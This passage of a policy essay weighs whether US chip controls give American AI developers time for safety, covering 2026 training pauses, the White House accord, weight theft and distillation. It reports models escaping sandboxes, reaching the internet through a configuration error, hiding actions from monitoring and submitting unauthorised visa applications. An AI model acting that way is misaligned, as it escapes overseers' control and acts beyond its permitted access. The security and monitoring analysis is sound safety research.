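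Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this has not yet happened. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports a second justification, that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached a danger threshold, because reaching one could trigger expensive precautions or a pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who pushed for the change at Anthropic writes that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers made none. The writer accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself.

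The new policy gives the safety argument some support, because a leading developer has now said in writing that it would use a significant lead to delay. But only one company has made this promise, it puts no number on "significant", and it has issued nine versions of the policy in under three years.

Chip controls alone can't trigger the promise in the first row, because the policy counts competitors from any country. Holding China back by two years would make no difference to that promise if OpenAI or Google were only a month behind Anthropic. The controls could matter more for the second row. If they kept less careful Chinese developers away from the frontier, Anthropic would need to be confident only in the safety measures of the few companies left there.

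### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training twice in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in. OpenAI also moved resources towards safety. According to Axios, the pause lasted two weeks and covered the training that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release.

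The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through flaws that OpenAI says it then fixed.

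Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

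The two pauses add up to at most 25 days, or about 12 percent of a seven-month lead over China. The pause that Aschenbrenner and Amodei have in mind would be about seven times as long as the two combined.

This is good evidence that a leading American developer will stop work when it discovers a serious failure, but much weaker evidence that the lead over China made stopping possible. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents, and a company in that position has legal and commercial reasons to stop however close its rivals are.

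OpenAI's nearest rivals are also American. For example, its models' hacking ability jumped in April 2026, the same month as Anthropic's. If OpenAI's closest American competitor is three weeks behind, an 11-day pause uses up about half of OpenAI's lead, and a six-month pause leaves it more than five months behind. The US lead over China doesn't change this unless the American companies slow down together, by law or by agreement.

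### The White House accord

The federal government has so far chosen a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of control:

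- The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and prevents them from gaining unintended access to computer systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems.
- An external auditor checks it independently.
- A committee of the company's board reviews the audits and makes sure that the company acts on them.

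At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors and form the internal teams by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a first board review by then. The signatories are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX.

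The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). None of the four layers requires a company to slow down or sets a level of risk at which it must stop. External audits could still be valuable, since outside evaluators found the weakness in OpenAI's monitoring.

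Trump's other measures also leave the pace of development to the companies. In June he ordered a system for government experts to examine frontier models before release, but participation is voluntary. In October he set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Crowell & Moring quotes its purpose as ensuring "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". This makes the lead a goal in itself rather than a way to gain time, which is its role in the safety argument.

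The task force may still produce binding rules. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force told developers to report incidents. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said the force was considering whether to make reporting mandatory and that developers are responsible if their products hack websites. He also said that the government should stay informed while "not holding people back from making these developments". The force is due to send Trump its recommendations in about February 2027.

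Other agencies are relying on existing law. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The Justice Department has a new task force, but Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters.

### Congress and the states

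The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would require frontier developers to report incidents, assess safety continually and submit to independent audits. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That power would be useful in an emergency, but it would not give companies a shared period for testing before anyone had identified such a risk.

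The bill covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 is above that threshold and OpenAI's GPT-5 is below it, although both estimates are speculative. A fixed threshold could therefore miss a capable model that took relatively little compute to train.

Other proposals go much further, such as a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can veto bills they pass.

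States have acted sooner than the federal government, and the administration has tried to stop them. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. California's SB 53 deals directly with catastrophic risk. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" laws.

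That pressure may have had some effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports a privacy group's view that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". But the original law mainly concerned discrimination, so its replacement is weak evidence about rules for catastrophic risk.

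The first version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues report that her version would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models. She may have to proceed without her Republican co-author, who has not agreed to the changes.

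### Mutually assured deregulation

Fear of losing to China may be one reason the United States has so few binding rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, describes a belief that the national security benefits of extra speed outweigh any risk that oversight would remove. He calls this belief "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds it throughout American politics. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Responding to a government consultation in 2025, OpenAI said that state AI rules could undermine national security, and Anthropic asked the government to remove regulatory barriers to rapid AI deployment.

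According to Abiri, dropping safety rules to win the race makes sense only if all three of these assumptions are true:

1. Moving faster for a while produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
3. Arriving first adds more to security than hasty development takes away.

Abiri rejects all three. He answers the first by pointing out that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model on a popular ranking fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Percentage gaps can make the two countries look closer than they are, but even the average lead of about seven months is far from the permanent advantage that would justify giving up safety rules.

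On the second assumption, Abiri argues that well-designed rules can make development smoother by reducing uncertainty. If he is right, the safety case for chip controls is also weaker, because American developers wouldn't need much of a lead to take precautions that add little time. If precautions are slow and expensive, a lead matters more for safety, but its holder also gives up more by using it for precautions and will face more pressure not to.

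He disputes the third, arguing that weak oversight gives adversaries better tools for disinformation, makes biological weapons easier to build, and eventually leads countries to deploy AGI they cannot control.

Abiri argues against speeding up AI development at home by removing safeguards. The best reply is that chip controls slow the rival down instead, so a government can combine them with rules for its own developers, as Amodei proposes. This reply is logically sound, but American policy has not worked that way so far. Broad chip controls had been in force for more than two years when Trump cancelled President Biden's AI safety order in January 2025 on the grounds that its "onerous" requirements threatened American leadership.

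Another possible reply is Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally. The argument is stronger for a company than for a country, because a national law would also bind all of the company's American competitors. Foreign competitors would remain, but the average lead of seven months gives the US some room to be stricter than they are.

Much of Abiri's evidence is statements by politicians and companies, which show that they use the race as an argument but not how often the argument succeeds. It did not succeed for the ban on state laws, which lost by 98 votes.

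### China by the same measures

Abiri sees a milder version of the same pattern in China. The government's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services are binding, but the government dropped the draft's requirements that every service get a licence before launch and meet a standard of truthfulness that developers could not realistically have achieved. Developers must still file details of their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values".

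China has had binding national rules for AI services since August 2023, while the United States relies on state laws and voluntary commitments. But the Chinese rules focus mainly on models' output, especially about politics. Abiri cites a Reuters report that the rules apply only to products offered to the public, so they would not cover a model that a company uses internally to write code or train its successor.

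| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| National rules for AI services | No comprehensive law | Interim Measures, binding since 2023 |
| Government checks on models | Voluntary review before release | Compulsory algorithm filings and security assessments |
| National rules for models used only inside the developer | Voluntary accord; the FRONTIER Act would add binding ones | None in the Interim Measures |
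| Plainly malicious requests that models obeyed under a common attack (2025) | 8 percent | 94 percent (DeepSeek) |

In practice, American developers seem to protect against misuse better than Chinese developers do. The large difference in the last row comes from a US government test of DeepSeek, so it may not hold for other Chinese companies or for newer models. But British and American testers found similarly weak safeguards in Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model's weights are now public.

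Chinese companies also appear to publish less about safety than American ones. Anthropic counted 3 Chinese developers out of 13 that had published safety test results, but it competes with these companies and gave no comparable figure for American developers. Anthropic publishes risk reports, with some passages removed, and has promised outside review. A published report shows that a company has examined a danger, but the company may still not have it under control.

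American and Chinese developers are harder to compare on how well they keep control of powerful models. Most of the known failures in 2026 happened at American companies. Besides the escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, MeriTalk reports. American companies have more capable agents, and outside evaluators look for such failures, so these companies would probably report more of them even if their precautions were better. The lack of comparable Chinese cases is not evidence that Chinese developers contain their models more reliably.

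If future Chinese models have safeguards like Kimi K3's, delaying those models helps prevent misuse even if American developers never pause. The case for delay is much weaker for loss of control, since OpenAI's agents broke out of the company's systems while it was ahead of every Chinese developer.

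## What happens to the lead if model weights are stolen?

The safety argument for chip controls assumes that the American lead in models survives theft. A developer may spend months and hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, but the result is a computer file, and a thief who copies it has the same model. The developer still has the original, so it may not notice the theft.

### What a thief gains

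Most obviously, someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the non-profit research organisation RAND, puts that cost at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1,000 would buy at least 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words. A thief also needs the architecture, which is the layout of the network, but RAND considers this harder to keep secret than the weights.

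A thief can also avoid the model's safeguards. Some safeguards are part of the weights because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that whoever obtains the weights could remove these safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version. Other safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, and a thief would not run them.

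The blog ai.rud.is (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but that Fable 5 comes with separate programs that block a wider range of requests. Mythos 5 has fewer such blocks, which makes it better at hacking, and is available by invitation only. Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would therefore also have Mythos 5.

Thieves can also steal unreleased models. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that it had trained an internal model it does not intend to release. Someone who stole such a model could have a more capable model than any on the market.

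Nobody can recall weights once they are public. A developer can close a customer's account or repair its own service, but it cannot delete copies from other people's computers.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and used their answers to define five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level is meant to stop a particular class of attacker.

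| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | Not specified |
| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic attempts, with moderate effort or no particular target | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and dishonest employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 4 |
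| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attackers, but for SL5, the highest level, it requires only a plausible claim that the system would. RAND also said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the measures in SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

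Attackers may also have moved up the scale since 2024. Anthropic (2026) says in a threat report that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. If so, a company that prepared for criminal gangs may now face attacks that used to require a government.

### How secure are developers now?

Developers do not say publicly which security level they have reached, so outsiders have to estimate. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with developers' security staff, so she is better informed than most outsiders. But this was a personal estimate in a May 2025 talk, and a lot may have changed since.

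Companies' published commitments were weaker still. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, criticised Google DeepMind for promising only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. OpenAI had promised no concrete security measures for models with comparable abilities. Both companies' actual security may have been better than what they promised.

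Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it expects to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It cannot guarantee how well its defences will work against future attackers, and it plans to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's safety policy recommends RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) for the whole industry and protection against insiders, including the chief executive. The roadmap does not claim that Anthropic has reached SL4.

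SL5 is further away. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker SL5 is meant to stop as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch to it within six months. Some of the work has to start years earlier because it requires new buildings and new security features in the chips.

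Nevo estimates full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, which is not much compared with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026, so time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that the isolated networks SL5 relies on would be feasible within one to two years. But it thought AI systems might fully automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027. If that forecast and the SL5 Task Force's schedule are both right, such systems would exist for a year or more before anyone could protect them from the most capable states.

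### Known thefts and leaks

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The leaks involved Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024, and RAND does not attribute either to a government.

The best-known espionage case concerns trade secrets rather than weights. According to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. They alleged he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal account between May 2022 and May 2023 while secretly working for two companies based in China. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them. Ding pleaded not guilty. Google did not detect unauthorised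 uploads until December 2023, seven months after the last upload in the indictment.

Anthropic has confirmed an incident that did not involve stolen weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at outside companies had unauthorised access to Anthropic's models, including Claude Mythos Preview, for several weeks. Anthropic did not notice the access itself and learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026.

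Despite warnings, no Chinese theft of a leading American model's weights has been documented. Alper writes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that there are few known cases of malicious actors stealing any model's weights. The article describes letters in which Representative Ro Khanna asked five American developers about every known attempt by China or another adversary to steal weights.

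The small number of public cases is only weak evidence that weights are safe. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Victims may also prefer to keep quiet, though a reporting law could change that. Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation in June that would classify the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident".

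### How long does it take to copy a model?

The size of a frontier model gives defenders some help. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and stores each one in a single byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and over a connection of 100 megabits per second it takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte |
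|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

A developer can build such a limit into the hardware around the computers that hold the weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose this as a hard cap that still works if other defences fail and nobody has detected the thief. A tight cap would slow a theft so much that the developer would have a good chance of discovering it, or would have replaced the model by the time the thief finished.

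RAND's experts argued about this measure more than most. Some considered it extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought it would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Part of the explanation may be that it suits some sites much better than others. Fireworks, the American company that hosts open-weight models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. If a tenth of those were output, at about four bytes each, its customers would receive

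4 trillion × 4 bytes = 16 terabytes a day,

which is 16 times the size of the model in the example. No cap on total output could protect weights at a company like that. But Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer whose AI systems do research inside the company, and there the results that need to leave the secure area could be far smaller than the model.

Limits on outgoing data do very little to protect research methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that such methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can pass on some of them. But someone who steals only a method still has to train a model with it. Chip controls therefore hinder both training and running a model based on stolen methods, but if the weights are stolen, they hinder only running it.

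### How many copies could a thief run?

An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them have

8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes,

which is enough for the one-terabyte model and about 128 gigabytes of work in progress. In October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s. A medium-sized company or a rich criminal group could afford one. The November rule on rented chips would not reliably prevent this either, since its threshold of about 758 H200s per data centre is enough for 94 such servers.

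Running a stolen model on a large scale is much harder. Assume for illustration that a server can handle 50 tasks at once. A million simultaneous tasks would then need 20,000 servers, or 160,000 H200s. That would be a large data centre, and more than the roughly 100,000 H200s that ByteDance's American licence allowed it to buy.

Even so, the Chinese government could probably find that many chips. They would be about 6 percent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies could use before the November rule. The United States could run the same model on roughly seven to sixteen times as much compute. Chip controls therefore limit how widely a thief can use a stolen model without preventing the thief from having it.

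If model weights are stolen, chip controls help least against a small group planning one attack, which needs only a few copies of the model. They help most against uses that need a great many chips, such as mass surveillance, attacks on thousands of targets at once and automated AI research. Automated research probably matters most for the lead, because it would let the thief improve the stolen model instead of just using it.

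Loss of control falls somewhere in between. A single unsupervised copy could do serious damage if it acted against its new owner's intentions, but it would need a lot of compute to develop more capable successors quickly.

### What if a state keeps the weights, or someone publishes them?

A state that stole a leading model would have good reasons to keep it secret, since publishing it would reveal the theft and give the model to the state's enemies. The danger would therefore come mainly from the state's own use of the model. In Anthropic's statement on open-weight models, Amodei argued that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its military and security services. A stolen model could be used in the same way.

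A secret theft would also undermine the plan to use the lead to proceed more cautiously. Suppose American developers believe they are seven months ahead and pause for six months to test their systems. If China already has a copy of their best model, scarce chips would still slow China down, but the Americans would be basing the length of their pause on an overestimate of their lead.

If a thief published the weights, anyone could get them, including terrorists and governments that the chip controls do not cover. Defenders would at least know about the theft and could start to prepare. The damage also depends on how soon a similar model would have been public anyway. If open-weight models are still four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, as AISI estimated in July 2026, a leak of the best closed model would give attackers its abilities about half a year early.

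Half a year can matter a great deal. If Mythos Preview had leaked just as Firefox's developers began a month of using it to fix bugs, attackers could have used it to look for the same bugs. The loss would be larger still if thieves took a model that its developer had held back and whose abilities no open-weight model was close to matching, especially in biology, where defences take longer to build.

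Publishing stolen weights creates a greater risk of misuse by individuals and small groups than secret theft by a state does. Secret theft is worse for the balance of power, however, and chip controls help most in that case.

### Does a larger lead invite theft?

A bigger lead makes a stolen model more valuable, because the thief saves more months of work. A simple calculation shows how this limits what chip controls can achieve. Suppose the leader is normally *L* months ahead and a rival steals its newest model. Assume that both countries then continue at their previous pace and that the rival uses the stolen model but learns nothing from it. After *t* months,

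lead = the smaller of *t* and *L*.

After a theft, the lead grows back as American developers build better models, until the rival's own models overtake the stolen one. The table shows the average lead if thefts happen regularly.

| Normal lead | Average with one theft a year | Average with one theft every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5 months | 1.5 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 1.5 months |
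| 24 months | 6 months | 1.5 months |

Anthropic estimated that tighter controls and measures against copying might produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. With one successful theft a year, extending the lead from 7 months to 24 would add only one month to the average lead. This calculation covers only who has the best model, so it leaves out the advantage of having more chips to run it on. It also leaves out the possibility that a rival could study a stolen model or use it in its own research, which could make the average lead shorter.

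The controls probably strengthen the incentive to steal weights, though it is hard to say by how much, and the incentive would be considerable without them. They make theft more attractive by cutting off other ways to catch up, but they also make stolen weights less useful to a country that can run fewer copies. Ding's alleged uploads began in May 2022, five months before the first broad chip restrictions, so the motive predates the controls. Thiergart adds that other countries with strong hacking forces would have reasons to attack American developers even if China had caught up.

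### What strong security costs

Strict security slows research. RAND says SL4 sacrifices significantly more productivity and convenience than lower levels, and its experts disagreed about whether developers had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. The draft SL5 standard keeps each group of computers that holds the weights inside a single facility and limits what passes between groups, which may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design meant only for running finished models, and even that design has limited connectivity and fixed software.

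Staff are another difficulty. Thiergart thinks that dividing information among employees as strictly as intelligence agencies do would be too expensive for AI companies, and that US government security clearances take too long. The companies also employ many foreign researchers whom they could not easily replace.

If security measures slowed American research by 10 percent, the lead would shrink by 2.4 months over two years. One theft a year takes slightly less, two months, off the average seven-month lead in the table. Very burdensome security could therefore use up the lead it was meant to protect. The two losses differ more when the lead is longer or thefts are more frequent, and the comparison leaves out the harm from misuse of stolen weights.

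Nevo argues that companies will underinvest in security without government help, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and fall behind their competitors if they alone invest heavily in it. He proposes that the government develop the necessary tools now and leave the decision to use them for later. This would avoid most of the delay to research today, although the facilities would still take years to build.

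Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check what a company is doing. Anthropic removes some passages from its public roadmap, partly to avoid informing attackers. Representative Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) says both companies gave some information about recent security incidents, but neither was as open as dozens of members of Congress had demanded. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies warned in a public letter in July 2026 that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Nvidia has an interest in this argument because it sells chips to people who run open-weight models. However, outside evaluators did find weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that OpenAI had missed.

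A developer can let inspectors in and still keep its secrets from the public. RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security standards, and concluded that verification and enforcement are both essential. The White House accord provides for outside auditors but has no formal way to enforce their findings.

Strong security has another benefit that doesn't depend on China. Thiergart and colleagues note that many defences against foreign states also help against an AI system that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. OpenAI's agents escaped their restricted environments more than once in 2026, so developers already need some of these defences.

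## Can a model be copied through ordinary access, and can access be restricted?

A rival can learn from an American model by opening accounts with the developer, asking the model questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Chip controls do not prevent the questioning, because the model answers on the American company's own chips.

### What distillation transfers

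In distillation, developers train one model, called the student, on the answers of another, called the teacher. The student's developer never gets the teacher's weights, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. It collects a large number of the teacher's answers and adjusts the student's weights until the student gives similar ones. AI companies often distill their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

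Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes two other ways to use a teacher model. A copier can have it write tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model's successful attempts. The copier can also have the teacher grade the attempts.

A student model, which is trained on another model's answers, learns only what those answers show. A worked solution to a programming problem shows each step, so coding and the use of software tools transfer well. Broad knowledge comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, and answers on a few subjects cannot replace it. Chan, the Brookings specialist on China, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that distillation matters mainly in post-training, the later stage that refines how a model performs particular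 tasks.

American developers also withhold some of the outputs that would be most useful for copying a model. They hide much of the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and the public versions of their models refuse many requests about hacking and biology. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek tried to get around the first restriction by showing Claude a finished answer and asking it to write out the reasoning behind it.

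The copier still needs chips to pretrain the student and to run its attempts in reinforcement learning, but learning from the answers takes little compute. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Suppose each was 2,000 tokens long, or 26 billion tokens in all, and MiniMax had pretrained its model on 15 trillion tokens. Each token takes about the same amount of computation in both stages, so going through the answers once would take

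26 billion ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.2 percent

of the compute used for pretraining. If the exchanges were ten times as long, the figure would still be below 2 percent. Anthropic argues that copying on a large scale requires advanced chips, and so strengthens the case for export controls. That is true of the model that does the learning. But a company that can already train a good model needs few extra chips to improve it with a competitor's answers.

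### What the American companies claim

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to a House committee accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. According to The News, OpenAI wrote in the memo that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had reached the models through third parties that hid where the requests came from.

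Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, partly through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

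The table gives the volumes claimed in 2026. The September figures come from MeriTalk, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, and International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

| Accuser | Accused | Claimed volume |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
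| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, September | Developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai | Nearly 200 million exchanges |
| NSA, FBI and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), September | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai | Billions of tokens in millions of interactions since late 2024 |
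| OpenAI, September | A core group linked to Moonshot | Related activity by more than 15,000 users |

DeepSeek, the most famous of these companies, accounts for less than 1 percent of the exchanges in Anthropic's February report. This is weak evidence that its models are mostly copies of Claude, although DeepSeek may have relied more on OpenAI's models.

The three American agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

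The Chinese government calls the claims "unfounded accusations" and says distillation is common across the industry. Moonshot told Chinese media in July that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime who accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

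The Indian Express' *Is China really stealing AI from American companies?* reports that some scholars think distillation could violate a federal trade secrets law, but American courts have not decided. Copyright may not apply, because the copier wants the model's general behaviour, not its exact words. Critics add that OpenAI and Anthropic trained their own models on other people's work. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers after a judge ruled that it had illegally downloaded millions of books.

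### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much distillation improved their models. The number of exchanges shows only that someone collected a lot of material. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of the disclosures measures the role of distillation in Chinese AI as a whole.

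Just Security says China's efficiency gains clearly "did not rest on engineering alone". Charles O'Neill, who runs model training at the American company Baseten, told The Indian Express that Chinese models owe less to Anthropic's than people say. Baseten sells access to Chinese models, so he is not neutral either. Both views are consistent with distillation mattering a good deal without being the main cause.

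Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and before the end of the month Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The timing casts doubt on this claim. Fable 5 was new in June and was offline from 12 June to the end of that month. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, but it had very little time.

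The best evidence that distillation matters comes from what happened when it became harder. Anthropic said in the autumn that new safeguards had cut the data harvested from its models by around 90 to 99 percent. Unnamed sources then told Reuters that better safeguards had slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot and had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. But new limits on rented chips arrived at the same time, and The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the chip limits alone could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more.

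Distillation also explains only some of what Chinese developers gain from American work. ChinaTalk estimates that following this work keeps them about seven months closer to the frontier, but that figure includes gains from published methods as well as from distillation.

Copiers can respond to one company's safeguards by switching to another company's models. Reuters' sources said that Moonshot had turned to models from Google and Meta. International Business Times UK relays a report that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their autumn models, though no public technical evidence supports it. Safeguards at one American company therefore protect its own models but not the American lead. Developers can also count only the copying they detect. A 90 percent cut from 200 million exchanges would still leave 20 million, more than Anthropic reported in February.

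*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's new defences stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which can draw out a model's hidden reasoning. Such measures don't stop copiers from buying records of other people's conversations, which Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes as a growing problem. The only sure way to prevent copying through ordinary access is not to offer the model to the public.

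### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The US government briefly tried to restrict access to models by law. The Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, would have controlled exports of closed models' weights. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 went further by covering people who used a model without receiving its weights.

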